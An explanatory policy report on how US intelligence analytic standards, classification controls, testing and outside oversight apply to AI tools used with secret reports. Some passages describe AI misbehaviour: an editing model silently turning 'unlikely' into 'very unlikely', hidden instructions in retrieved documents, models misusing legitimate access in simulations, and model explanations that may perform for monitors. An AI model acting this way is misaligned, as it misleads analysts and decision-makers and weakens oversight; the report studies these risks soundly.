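| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
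| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

ODNI strongly discourages mixing the two sets of terms, and a paper that mixes them must state that the paired terms mean the same thing. The probability bands are wide and share boundaries, so a change from "unlikely" to "very unlikely" could reflect almost no change in the analyst's estimate, or a fall of 40 percentage points.

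Likelihood is how probable an event is, while confidence is how good the basis for that judgement is. For example, an analyst could have high confidence that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. To prevent confusion, ICD 203 forbids stating a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

### Citing reports and citing AI tools

A companion directive, ICD 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, from ODNI, requires an analyst to add a numbered endnote whenever a judgement depends on a source. The endnote gives the source's originator, date and classification, with enough detail for a reader to find the original. The analyst must also describe factors that affect the source's credibility where they bear on a judgement. She must take these descriptions from the original secret report, and flag and justify any substantial change. If a model shortened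 "an untested source" to "a source", she would have to restore "untested" or explain why it was removed.

ODNI also "strongly" encourages a source summary statement, which identifies the most important sources and where they conflict. The caveat that the model deleted from the port paragraph served that purpose. Because such statements are optional, the deletion did not clearly break ICD 206. The endnote would still give the main report's date, but a reader would have to look it up and would still not know how much depended on that report.

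ODNI signed Intelligence Community Standard 206-01 on 2 December 2024, adding rules for citing AI. The standard covers publicly available information, commercially available information and the intelligence that analysts derive from them. According to Federal News Network, the standard replaced a 2017 version that ODNI had not made public.

Pangea Research explains that the standard treats an AI tool as a source. An analyst must cite the tool in enough detail for readers to judge what it contributed and how far to trust it. The details that affect a generative model's answer include its version, the prompt and any standing instructions. A sample citation from Babel Street, a software vendor, includes a full prompt asking for a city's history in a formal tone, with citations from National Geographic.

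These rules probably do not apply to the port example. According to MeriTalk, the standard covers products that draw on all kinds of sources, not just open-source papers, but it governs how they use public and commercial information, and the port analyst had three secret reports. It seems a stretch to count a commercial model's output as commercially available information, because the definition covers information of a type that companies customarily sell to the public, and no company sells summaries of secret reports.

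Analytic standards are even harder to apply to a model used only for editing, because it isn't supposed to contribute any information. An analyst wouldn't think to cite it, just as they wouldn't cite a spellchecker.

ODNI could extend the rules. ICD 206 directs agencies to report new kinds of source that don't fit the existing citation format, so that ODNI can consider writing guidance. Jason Barrett, the intelligence community's executive for open-source intelligence, called Standard 206-01 "the first of several updates" in GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*. The Federation of American Scientists' list of public directives, *Intelligence Community Directives*, includes no equivalent for AI used on classified reports.

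The rules on keeping records have a similar gap. If an analyst cites a source that may disappear, such as a chat transcript, her agency must keep a record of it for at least a year. If the paper's judgements cover a set period, the agency must keep that record for the period or five years, whichever is shorter. The agency must also keep the finished paper with its full sourcing. ICD 206 does not require it to keep earlier drafts or uncited conversations with a model.

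### The port paragraph, standard by standard

The table applies each standard to the edited paragraph, and shows what someone would need to see in order to spot a problem.

| Standard | Effect of the model's edit | What would reveal a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Objectivity | Greater certainty with no new evidence or reasoning | Both drafts |
| Political independence | No sign of a breach | – |
| Timeliness | Met | – |
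| All available sources | Met; all three reports remain | – |
| 1. Source quality | Loses the main report's age and importance | Endnote for the age; earlier draft for the importance |
| 2. Uncertainty | Lowers the probability and drops a reason for doubt | Finished text for the thin explanation; both drafts for the changed probability |
| 3. Information and judgement | Met; "we judge" and "reports" remain | – |
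| 4. Alternatives | None; neither version explores a closure | Finished text |
| 5. Implications | None; neither version explains what a closure would mean | Finished text |
| 6. Logical argument | Stronger conclusion from the same evidence | Finished text, for a careful reader |
| 7. Change from earlier papers | Possibly an unexplained shift | Previous assessment |
| 8. Accuracy | Sends a message the analyst didn't intend | Both drafts, or the analyst's own account |
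| 9. Visual information | Not relevant | – |

The analyst is responsible for the most obvious faults in the finished text. She didn't discuss what would happen if the port closed, and the model didn't add that discussion. A reviewer who saw only the final version might send the paper back for that omission and never question "very unlikely", which is an acceptable term on the scale.

The clearest breach is of ICD 203's rule on accuracy, under which the message a reader receives "should be the one the analyst intended to send". The analyst intended to send "unlikely". She might reply that she read the edited version and agreed with it, in which case it became her message and she should be able to defend the lower probability. If she missed the change, she failed to check her paper. She is answerable either way, which is a strength of this approach, but the finished text can't show whether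 she agreed to the change or missed it.

The seventh rule offers an easy check that doesn't require seeing the draft. If the agency's assessment last month also called a closure "unlikely", the new paper should explain why the chance has fallen. If it doesn't, a reader with last month's paper could ask why. This works only for subjects that an agency covers repeatedly, and only if someone compares the papers.

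### How the agencies enforce the standards

Each agency must run a programme that evaluates its products against ICD 203 and report on it every year. ODNI's deputy director for Mission Integration runs a second programme across the intelligence community. That office chooses subjects or regions to examine each year, gives agencies its rating criteria and prepares findings for Congress. Agencies use the results to improve training, and the latest amendment to the directive requires them to train analysts in the standards every year.

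These evaluators judge finished papers, so they too would miss the changed probability. They might also rate some machine-edited papers too highly, because a model can learn to give a paper the form of a good assessment, with a clear main point, approved terms and an alternative in the last paragraph, without improving the judgement in it.

Analysts can also complain to the Analytic Ombuds, a position ICD 203 creates. The Ombuds is a senior ODNI official who advises the Director on objectivity and cannot hold another post there. The Ombuds can counsel analysts, arbitrate disputes, recommend changes and open inquiries into poor tradecraft or political bias. Analysts at other agencies must first use their own agency's procedures, unless they believe those procedures won't keep the complaint confidential. The directive does not list withdrawing a paper or punishing anyone among the Ombuds's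 powers.

An analyst whose editing tool keeps making her judgements stronger than she wrote them could report this to the Ombuds as a tradecraft problem. The Ombuds also sets the requirements for tracking and categorising complaints. A category for AI edits would help show whether several agencies were having the same trouble with the same model, but there is no public sign that such a category exists.

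ICD 203 and ICD 206 appear to remain in force, but it is less clear how well the offices behind them survived 2025 and 2026. In January 2026, ODNI's leadership page listed William Ruger as deputy director for Mission Integration, the official who oversees both the evaluations and the Ombuds. Bill Pulte became acting Director in June and forced Ruger out, according to Jewish Insider's *Acting DNI Pulte forces out top Gabbard deputy Will Ruger* (2026). Pulte removed roughly 50 staff in less than a week, according to DiMolfetta's *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a "hollowing out" of the National Intelligence Council, which had lost about 20 people, including the senior officers for Russia, China and Europe.

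Jay Clayton took over as Director in August. Palmer (2026), in *Secret Chaos Inside Trump’s Spy Agency Exposed*, cites a New York Times report that he wants to return ODNI to its traditional work of coordinating the agencies. In October, Intelligence Online's *L'analyse se réorganise dans une ODNI en perte de vitesse* (2026) reported that Trent Maul, who heads ODNI's analytic work, was gaining powers. A senior official is therefore in charge of analysis again, but public reports do not show whether Maul has taken on Ruger's duties under ICD 203, how many evaluators remain or who now serves as Ombuds.

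In *Gradually, and Then Suddenly*, Curlee and Feinberg (2026) wrote in July as though the Ombuds still existed, but they doubted the post's independence because they thought the official answers to the same leaders who would pressure analysts. ICD 203 partly supports this view. It requires the Ombuds to operate independently but also to report to the deputy director for Mission Integration, whom Pulte could remove within days of arriving.

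Analysts do face political pressure. Senator Mark Warner's office (2025) described emails in which Joe Kent, an aide to Tulsi Gabbard, pressed the Council to rewrite an assessment of Venezuela's links to a criminal gang. Kent wanted a version that could not be "used against the DNI or POTUS" (the Director or the President). The Council kept its conclusion, and Gabbard then removed its acting head, according to Curlee and Feinberg. Because Kent was asking other people to change the emphasis, they could refuse and keep the emails. If an official asked a drafting tool to make the same link sound stronger, the tool might well comply, and other people might not know.

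Another question is who decides that a paper has failed. In February 2026 the CIA retracted or revised 19 products on the advice of the President's Intelligence Advisory Board. *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products* (2026), a statement from Senator Mark Warner's office, objected that political appointees should not make such judgements. Warner is a Democratic critic of the administration, and his statement doesn't discuss the quality of the 19 papers. But the episode shows that withdrawing a paper is a real consequence, and that analysts may not trust those who impose it. Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* (2026) cites a survey in which CIA analysts worried about political influence on their objectivity.

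The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) describes a bill that would require every agency to survey its staff on analytic objectivity each year and send the results to the intelligence committees. The survey could easily include a question about AI tools.

### The Belfer proposal and the Air Force's question

ICD 203 does not mention AI. The intelligence community's AI directive, ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), requires agencies to design and deploy their AI tools so that staff can follow ICD 203 and ICD 206, and it defers to ICD 203 on analytic bias. Neither ICD 203 nor ICD 505 explains what an analyst should do when a tool changes her judgement.

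McMahon wants to amend ICD 203 so that analysts who use generative AI "to inform analytic judgments" would have to rely on their own independent judgement and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. He confines the rule to judgements because agencies use AI so widely to sort data that analysts often can't tell where it was used. He also sees limits to a simple note disclosing that AI helped with a paper, because analysts can't disclose a tool if they don't know that someone else used it at an earlier stage.

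The amendment would only partly cover the port case. The analyst had reached her judgement before she opened the editing tool, so she could fairly claim that the tool had not informed her thinking. She would still struggle to explain why the published paper said "very unlikely". Extending the rule to tools that edit a judgement would cover the case fully, but it would also cover almost everything an analyst writes.

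McMahon also proposes criteria for testing tools against the third and fourth tradecraft rules. A tool should cite original documents, mark what it has quoted and add no descriptions that the sources don't support. His example is a surveillance report in which a driver runs red lights and goes the wrong way down a one-way street. The tool should give those facts before it suggests that the driver was trying to evade surveillance. If a later report shows that the driver was someone else, the tool should revise its conclusion. When it offers an alternative explanation, it should be able to state why that alternative was less persuasive.

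He also recommends a standing working group on AI and the standards, and an exercise in which one committee imagines how agencies will use a tool in a crisis and another works out how the tool could contribute to a failure. ODNI has not added his wording to the public text of ICD 203.

The intelligence staff of the US Air Force's 55th Wing, which flies reconnaissance aircraft, has asked researchers how anyone can verify that a model meets the standards of objectivity, political independence and traceability to sources. The question appears in Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*. The unit is keen to use models and considers their ability to summarise "too powerful a tool to ignore". But it points out that a model can invent sources and give different answers to identical requests, and that nobody would trust a human analyst who did this.

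Traceability is the easiest of the three to check, because a person can compare each sentence with the report it cites. Objectivity and political independence are harder to check, because a single paper may look balanced by chance. A tester would need to give the model the same reports many times, vary the hints about what the reader hopes to hear, and see whether the judgement changed. This experiment on the model would differ from the reviews of papers that ICD 203 provides for.

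### Confidence, reasoning and the comparison with people

Some of the standards are worded as if a person did the thinking. ICD 203 refers to "the analyst's confidence" in the basis for a judgement, and that confidence may depend on the evidence, the logic and the analyst's understanding of the topic. A model can write "we have high confidence", and the phrase may fit the evidence, but it does not describe the confidence of anyone accountable for the judgement until an analyst has examined the basis herself.

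She can do that easily with three reports. Suppose instead that a model had summarised 400 and she had read 12 of them. She could honestly state her confidence in what the 12 showed. She would be relying on the model for the other 388, and her confidence in those should depend on how well it had performed on similar material. The first tradecraft rule covers methodologies as well as sources, so it allows her to tell readers this. Telling them would be useful only if the agency had measured the model's performance and given her the result.

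Endnotes show which reports a paper cites but not why one outweighed another. If a model had drafted the port paragraph from scratch, even perfect endnotes would not show whether it gave more weight to the first report because the source had a good record or just because the search system had listed it first. The analyst can reweigh the evidence herself, but then she is doing much of the work the tool was supposed to save.

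Defenders of the standards can reasonably reply that human reasoning isn't fully visible either. Analysts become attached to earlier judgements, and they can give sincere explanations that leave out what persuaded them. ICD 203 reflects this by directing them to use techniques that "reveal and mitigate bias". It addresses the problem by requiring a written argument that others can test, whatever the author was thinking. A paper is good if the evidence supports its conclusion and it deals fairly with the alternatives, no matter who or what drafted it.

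This argument is persuasive for a paper that someone checks thoroughly. It is a weaker reason to trust the whole system, because the standards have a modest record even with human authors. Curlee and Feinberg credit ICD 203 with making different agencies' papers easier to compare, but judge that the improvements were largely marginal. People also make different mistakes, so they can catch each other's. A colleague at another agency who has followed the port for years may object to "very unlikely" during coordination, but she is less likely to object if the same model edited her own draft and pushed it in the same direction.

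A model is easier than a person to test repeatedly. An agency could give it the port paragraph a thousand times, changing only the age of the main report, and count how often "unlikely" became "very unlikely". A human editor would not tolerate so many repetitions and would remember the earlier ones. But the analyst has neither the time nor the access to run such a test before her deadline, and ICD 203 does not assign it to anyone else.

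## The view that technical controls should enforce the rules: clearances, access limits and testing

An agency could run that test itself before approving the editing tool, and reject it if it strengthened too many judgements. Supporters of technical controls want agencies to do this routinely. They also want the system to block anything the rules forbid, such as showing an officer a report she has no permission to read.

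Supporters of technical controls point to the pressure analysts work under. An analyst two hours from a deadline has to remember who may read each report, which agency must approve its reuse and which of her tool's edits need checking. Her manager may also be pushing her to use the tool. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a US official who won't meet staff about a product unless they have run it through AI at least once. Supporters argue that software applies the same rules however tired or senior the user is.

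People's mistakes in applying secrecy rules give this argument some support. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes what defence officials told companies in August 2026. They said the hundreds of people who decide what is secret were working with archaic programs, with results that included high error rates and frequent over-classification. The officials were looking for a replacement system, so they had some reason to describe the old one harshly.

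### What clearances and markings secure

The White House's *Executive Order 13526 Classified National Security Information* (2009) sets three levels of classification, based on the harm to national security officials could reasonably expect from a leak: damage for Confidential information, "serious" damage for Secret, and "exceptionally grave" damage for Top Secret. The official who classifies something must be able to identify or describe the damage, and should choose the lower level if there is significant doubt about the level.

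A Top Secret clearance does not entitle its holder to every Top Secret document. According to The IT Law Wiki's summary of the order, a reader must generally also have signed a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know, meaning that an assigned task requires the information. Some material is in a compartment, a subset that requires separate approval. An officer approved to read reports from one group of agents may have no access to reports from another, even if both sets are Top Secret.

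Originator control, or ORCON, lets the agency that produced a report decide where it goes next. ODNI's 2012 policy *Application of Dissemination Controls* requires the originator's advance permission for most sharing beyond the report's authorised readers. The same limit applies to any assessment that uses the report, so one ORCON sentence can narrow the readership of a ten-page paper. The originator has three days to review a request and can generally extend that to seven with a justification, but must answer urgent requests within 24 hours.

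Markings carry these limits from one document to the next. Under the White House order, anyone who summarises classified information must carry the relevant markings forward, list the sources, and identify themselves in the new document by name and position or by a personal identifier. A language model can therefore suggest a marking, but an identified person must take responsibility for it. Assessments often don't identify anyone responsible for their judgements. Over-marking is also an error, since ODNI's *ICD 710* tells writers to use the lowest appropriate classification and the least restrictive controls.

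All these rules concern who may see information. A clearance is a finding about a person's trustworthiness and right of access, not the soundness of her analysis. The port analyst was entitled to read all three of her reports. Even if her tool had run on an approved network and marked its paragraph perfectly, "very unlikely" would still have been stronger than she intended. Access controls can't catch that kind of error, though testing might.

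### How a retrieval system can enforce the limits

With retrieval, documents stay in a database until someone asks a question, so the system can check permissions each time. In outline, it should:

1. Confirm who is asking, for example with a smart card and a PIN.
2. Read the user's attributes from a directory that the user can't edit. These include clearance level, compartments, agency and current assignment.
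3. Compare those attributes with the markings on each document, discard everything the user may not see, and pass only the rest to the model.
4. Propose a marking for the answer, based on the documents the model received, for a person to confirm.
5. Keep each session's text separate, so that one user's documents never turn up in another user's answer.

The order of the third step matters because a model can't reveal a document it never received. Giving the model every document and instructing it to keep some secret is less reliable, since models don't follow instructions perfectly and a persistent user might find a wording that gets round them. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of the technical literature, describes newer systems that filter text in finer detail and recheck permissions just before the text reaches the model.

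This design also works with a model that rarely refuses requests. The Pentagon asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates", according to records that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). That request would be alarming if the model's refusals were protecting the secrets. If a separate filter protects them, a more compliant model can't reveal any more of them, although it may be more willing to strengthen a judgement on request.

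The intelligence community had worked out much of the logic for controlling access to documents before it adopted language models. ODNI's *ORCON Need-To-Know Access*, a technical specification, sets out how to combine a document's attributes with a user's to reach a yes-or-no decision on access. ODNI wrote it because local systems had interpreted the same policies differently. It applies to software as well as people, which is useful now that agencies want AI agents to fetch documents. An agent should have no more access than the officer it is working for. Otherwise, the officer could use it to get documents she isn't allowed to see.

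Need to know is the hardest attribute to automate. A clearance rarely changes, but an officer's tasks may change every week, and a supervisor has to keep the officer's directory entry up to date. If the entry is too broad, the filter lets through documents the officer shouldn't see, and if it is too narrow, she misses relevant reports and may not realise it.

Filtering also can't make a permitted document safe. As *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* explains, an attacker with few privileges can hide instructions in a low-classification document, and a model that reads it may follow them. A strict filter would still limit what the model could reveal to the user, but it would not stop the planted text from distorting the answer.

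### An invented example: two users and four documents

Suppose the port analyst and a naval planner both ask a retrieval system whether the port is likely to close in the next 30 days. The analyst has a Top Secret clearance and approval for the compartment that protects the agent in the port. The planner has a Secret clearance and no compartments. The database holds four relevant documents:

| Document | Marking | Analyst | Planner |
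|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Published timetable of berths | Unclassified | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Plan for a US supply ship to visit | Secret; naval planners only | No | Yes |
| 3. Agent's report on berth assignments | Top Secret; compartment | Yes | No |
| 4. Another agency's report that ministers discussed a closure | Secret; ORCON, with the analyst's agency as an authorised reader | Yes | No |

The analyst has the higher clearance but can't see the ship's plan, because her task doesn't require it. The model uses documents 1, 3 and 4 to answer her, and the answer takes on all their restrictions: Top Secret, the compartment and originator control. The planner therefore can't read it, although he is the one who must decide whether to prepare another route.

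The planner's own answer draws on documents 1 and 2 and is classified Secret. Neither document mentions a closure, so the model may generate a confident prediction that the port will stay open. The filter has worked correctly, but the planner doesn't know how much information he is missing.

The system could warn a user that it had withheld reports, but that would reveal that they exist, which may itself be secret. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) covers several defences against this kind of leak, in which users probe a system to find out whether it holds a particular document. One reasonable compromise is to add the same notice to every answer, whether or not the system has withheld anything. The notice could state that the answer uses only documents the user may see, and that others may exist.

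A version of the assessment that leaves out how the agency got its information would be more useful to the planner. ODNI tells originators of ORCON material to separate the substance from the sources. The analyst's agency could do this for the agent's report, and the analyst could ask the other agency to release the substance of document 4. If the ship was due soon, she could request an answer within 24 hours.

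### When separate facts add up to a secret

Checking documents one at a time misses aggregation, in which harmless facts become sensitive when combined. In an example from the Wharton School's Mack Institute, a satellite image of a field may not need classification on its own, but adding the date, the location and the satellite's orbit could make the finished product highly classified. The White House order allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an association that the individual items do not, and if that association meets the usual test of damage.

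Secret facts can combine in the same way. Suppose the planner next asks where the supply ship will moor. Document 2 gives the date but not the berth, and document 1 shows that only one suitable berth is free that day. The model combines these facts and names the berth. An official might well decide that the berth and date together should be Top Secret. But the planner had permission to read both documents, and if the answer took the higher of their two markings, it would be labelled only Secret.

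ICD 505, the intelligence community's AI directive, requires officials to consider "classification by compilation" when they classify a model's output. Software can easily compare two labels, but determining what two facts reveal together is much harder. A user could also collect the pieces over several weeks. Keeping sessions apart prevents leaks between users but stops the model from detecting this pattern, so a separate monitor would have to look for it.

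The Pentagon is nevertheless giving software a larger role in classification. According to Lawrence, an October 2026 memorandum ordered a small trial of an Air Force system, the Automated Classification Management Environment, to begin within six months. If the trial succeeds, the system will become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for the department's original classification decisions. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security told the outlet that automation could reduce mislabelling. He also warned that errors might spread faster and that an adversary could piece together secrets from declassified fragments. Automation also poses a problem for accountability, because an official who routinely accepts the system's suggestions would still be the named classifier without having made much of a decision.

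### Models trained on classified material

The limits are much harder to enforce when a model is trained on documents than when it retrieves them. A retrieved document keeps its own marking, so the system can withhold it from a particular user. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, and many documents influence each one. The system therefore has no simple way to remove the agent's report when the planner asks a question, or to tell which reports shaped a given sentence. The Mack Institute warns that a model may draw on sensitive training data without reciting it, and that built-in refusals are an imperfect safeguard.

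In ICD 505, ODNI requires each agency's chief AI officer to decide whether a model has "the reasonable potential to reveal or recreate" classified data it has been exposed to. If it does, all its output takes the highest classification and most restrictive controls of that data by default. Suppose an agency trained such a model on 100,000 Secret reports and a single Top Secret report from a compartment. Even its summary of a newspaper article would initially carry the compartment's marking, though staff could change this if established classification guidance allowed it. The agency would also have to run the model on a network approved for that data. The directive may no longer be in force, but the problem would exist without it.

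Training a separate model for each group of users quickly becomes impractical, because ten compartments produce 1,024 possible combinations of access. Retrieval can serve every combination with one model and one filter.

Training is attractive because a model could learn the vocabulary and patterns of secret reporting, while retrieval supplies only a few pages of it at a time. In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments where companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* reproduces the opening of that report, which warned that surveillance reports and battlefield assessments could "become embedded into the models themselves".

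According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, training would take place in accredited data centres on a copy of the model. The Pentagon would continue to own the data, company staff would need clearances to see it, and a trial on unclassified data would come first. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* covers the same plan but cites MIT Technology Review as its source, so it isn't independent confirmation.

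No one has publicly confirmed that this training has begun, and no model is publicly known to have leaked classified data it was trained on. In September, Vincent described "military-tuned" models on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, but that platform is for unclassified work, and a company can tune a model for military users without classified data.

### Isolated networks and NSPM-12

Agencies also protect classified data by running models on networks with no connection to the internet. *Generative AI for FFRDCs* (Maiya, 2025) describes an open-source toolkit that lets government researchers run models on their own machines, so sensitive documents don't have to leave them. Isolation keeps text away from the supplier and makes outside attacks harder. But it doesn't stop a cleared user inside the network from reading another compartment's reports, so the agency still needs the filter. A small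 industry now works on these problems. Nicolas Chaillan, who founded one of its companies, told Fortune (2026) that the market was probably worth $2 billion.

An isolated network still needs people to install updates and fix faults, and for a commercial model these may be supplier staff with clearances. In NSPM-11, the White House told agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies to protect their technology, which may include help with vetting personnel. An engineer's clearance to work near secret documents doesn't show whether his latest update changed how the model words probabilities.

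NSPM-12, the June 2026 memorandum on national security systems, strengthens the central rules on separating classification levels. It replaces a 1990 directive and a 2022 memorandum, and confirms the NSA director as "National Manager" for these systems. Through the Committee on National Security Systems, the director sets requirements for keeping levels apart, both on different systems and on a shared one. The requirements for shared systems are the important ones for a model that serves users with different clearances. The director also tests cross-domain solutions, devices or programs that control what passes between networks at different levels. Agencies must follow the committee's directives, and in an emergency the director can order an agency to act on a threatened system.

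The memorandum only partly covers intelligence work. It orders the committee to ask cloud companies for recommended security settings, but excludes clouds that support compartmented intelligence missions. It leaves the existing commercial cloud services that the CIA provides for other agencies to negotiation between the CIA and the committee. New rules on reporting security incidents were to follow in three stages of up to 60 days each, so agencies could have until 9 December 2026 to adopt them. The memorandum mentions AI only where it requires a report on cloud services to be coordinated with NSPM-11's plan for computing resources.

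NSPM-11 also directs agencies to start exchanging data and models across "multiple enclaves", meaning separate protected networks. Sharing could save every agency from building the same tool. But a model trained on one enclave's secrets could carry them into another, so agencies should assess what it might "reveal or recreate" before they share it.

### Testing before and after deployment

Testers can check an access filter fairly thoroughly, because it should always return the same result for the same user and document. They can plant a harmless fake report above a user's clearance level, ask for it in hundreds of ways, and count the test as failed if the report appears even once. They can also test combinations of clearance, compartment and marking automatically.

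Suppose an editing tool leaves the port paragraph's "unlikely" unchanged in all of 1,000 independent trials. By a standard rule of thumb, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its true error rate is about three divided by the number of trials, or 0.3 per cent. The tool could therefore still strengthen up to 30 judgements in every 10,000 similar edits. The result applies only to paragraphs like those tested, so the testers would need to vary the subject, the sources and the instruction.

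The public record contains more about security tests than about tests of whether a model preserves caveats. Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that the Pentagon approved ChatGPT for unclassified work in August 2026 after "months of security testing". According to the House Republican Policy Committee's (2026) summary, a June 2026 executive order creates a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities and a voluntary way to give the government early access. An agency could learn from such tests that a model is secure or good at hacking without learning whether it preserves caveats.

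Congress has asked for some of the necessary facilities. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3334m*, the statute on intelligence AI requires secure testing environments and policies on testing for attacks, and it covers tracking linked systems when a model changes. The test range planned under NSPM-11 would also help, if money is available.

Tests have to continue after deployment because the system keeps changing, and ICD 505 lets each agency decide how often to run them. The Pentagon, for example, had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work from Anthropic's models to other companies' by 10 September 2026, its technology chief, Emil Michael, told Vincent and other reporters. An agency that had carefully measured how the old model edited probabilities would have to repeat those measurements on the new one.

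### Vetting a model like a trusted insider

Some specialists think agencies should go further and vet a model roughly as they vet a cleared officer. Graves (2026), in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, argues that a model with sensitive access, an assigned task and some discretion is in a position like an insider's. She cites laboratory simulations in which models sometimes used legitimate access in unauthorised ways. Her main concern in intelligence work is that a model can shape a judgement just by choosing which reports an analyst sees first.

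Graves, who teaches intelligence studies at The Citadel, a military college, proposes that each agency have a counterintelligence officer who would track what each model can access and which intelligence products it has influenced. The officer would recheck models periodically, much as agencies reinvestigate cleared staff. If a model proved unreliable, the officer would help work out which assessments to reopen. A supplier that repairs its model still can't recall an assessment that a policymaker has already used.

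Her proposal draws on the record of human spies. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed polygraph tests while living far beyond his visible means. Graves concludes that a monitoring method is weak if its subject can perform for it, and that a model's written explanation of its reasoning may be no better than a polygraph. But agencies can copy a model, pause it and study its internal activity, none of which they can do with an officer. She thinks this makes failing to inspect a model harder to excuse.

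The comparison works well for access and rechecking, but less well elsewhere. Background investigators look for debts, foreign ties and other signs of motive, which don't apply to a model. One model may serve thousands of officers at once, so a flaw in it could affect many papers on the same day, and an update could change its behaviour overnight. An agency also can't discipline a model as it would a dishonest officer. "Clearing" a model would therefore have to mean that a named official had approved it for a particular use and would answer for that decision.

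### The cost of strict controls

Critics object that strict controls drive people to tools outside the agency's control. An official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a paid Claude account at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems, where the official couldn't build agents or connect the approved tool to an inbox. This is one person's estimate about an unclassified platform, and the official didn't describe taking sensitive work home. Still, a twelvefold difference is a strong temptation to use outside tools. An isolated network makes it hard to copy a secret report into a public chatbot, but an analyst can type a question from memory, which alone may reveal what her agency is interested in.

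Controls can also damage intelligence work. According to *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, protections commonly reduce a system's usefulness, its speed or the quality of its search results. A three-day wait for permission to share a report may be too long in a crisis. Overcautious markings can keep an assessment from the military planner or ally who needs it. ICD 505 reflects this concern by applying the intelligence community's "responsibility to provide" principle to the data AI tools can reach.

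Supporters of technical controls reply that much of the delay comes from manual checks. A filter can decide almost instantly whether the planner may read a document, and originators can approve likely readers in advance. Agencies can also give analysts less reason to use the tool at home by making the approved one good enough to use. This reply is convincing for access rules, which computers handle well, but weaker for tests of writing quality, which take time and may delay a tool that analysts badly want. Testing in proportion to risk would help, because a tool for reformatting tables would reach users sooner than one for drafting key judgements.

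Urgent cases need an override. ODNI directs officers to treat a request as an emergency if there is an imminent threat to life and they need an answer in less than eight hours. A retrieval system could offer a similar emergency override. An audit log would record who used it and why, and a supervisor would review each use afterwards. If officers used the override every day, the supervisor would have good reason to change the ordinary rule.

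## The view that people outside the agencies must be able to check

A supervisor who reviews emergency overrides works for the same agency as the officers who used them. So does almost everyone else who might catch a bad edit, from the analyst's manager to the engineers who tested the tool. Supporters of outside oversight see this as a serious weakness, even if those people are good at their jobs. If an agency writes its own rules for AI, applies them in secret and decides what they mean, nobody is in a position to tell it when it gets them wrong. Even honest officials who chose a tool and praised it in public have reasons to think its mistakes are minor.

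Elsewhere in government, many errors come to light because people complain. Someone wrongly refused a benefit gets a letter and can appeal, but someone wrongly linked to a crime in an intelligence report usually never hears about it. Reason's *The Intelligence Community's AI Revolution* describes a 2019 project in which the DIA asked a small AI company to map fentanyl distribution networks. The company's systems identified 400 per cent more people engaged in illicit activity than older methods had. That figure doesn't show how many of them were identified correctly, and anyone listed by mistake had no practical way to object. Reason calls for regular, independent audits because AI predictions about people are hard to challenge.

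Readers of an assessment are in a similar position. A naval planner who reads that the port is "very unlikely" to close doesn't know that the analyst wrote "unlikely", so he has no reason to complain until the port closes and a ship is stuck there.

Politicians in both parties accept the principle. Rick Crawford (2026), the Republican who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, said its members have a "heightened responsibility" to oversee agencies whose work the public can't see. The argument became stronger in October, when Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, also took over the White House's AI portfolio, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*. Clayton now leads discussions of national technology policy and sets the rules for AI in intelligence work. Even if he does both jobs well, he is poorly placed to judge whether his own rules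 are strict enough.

### What each overseer can see and compel

| Overseer | What it can see | What it can force |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional intelligence committees | Intelligence activities, about which agencies must keep them "fully and currently informed" | Documents and testimony by subpoena; budgets; new laws |
| Inspectors general | Their agency's staff and records | Documents from suppliers by subpoena; no power to change a policy or an assessment |
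| Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor | Agency programmes and spending, usually when Congress asks | No subpoenas or lawsuits for records of activities the President designates as foreign intelligence |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Agency records on counterterrorism | Nothing; it gives advice |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | Applications for surveillance, and procedures for handling what it collects | Changes to the surveillance, or an end to it |
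| Whistleblowers | Whatever they come across at work | Nothing directly; they can alert an inspector general and Congress |

The committees have the broadest powers, but they depend on agencies to tell them where to look. Agency heads must report significant intelligence failures, and they decide which failures are significant. A model that added "very" to one judgement would not meet that standard, though one that strengthened judgements in several hundred papers probably would. The agency could report the larger failure only if it had noticed it.

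The Senate Intelligence Committee is also divided over how much oversight it should do. Its members approved the annual intelligence bill 14 to 3 in May, according to its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the committee for more than 25 years, voted against the bill and called it "a dramatic retreat" from oversight. Among other changes, it would end Senate confirmation for the top lawyers at the CIA and ODNI. Wyden also objected that the chairman had refused to allow votes on his two amendments about classified activities. The chairman ruled that they had missed the committee's deadline, and the committee upheld his ruling 9 to 8. Because the activities are secret, voters can't tell whether Wyden's concerns about them were justified.

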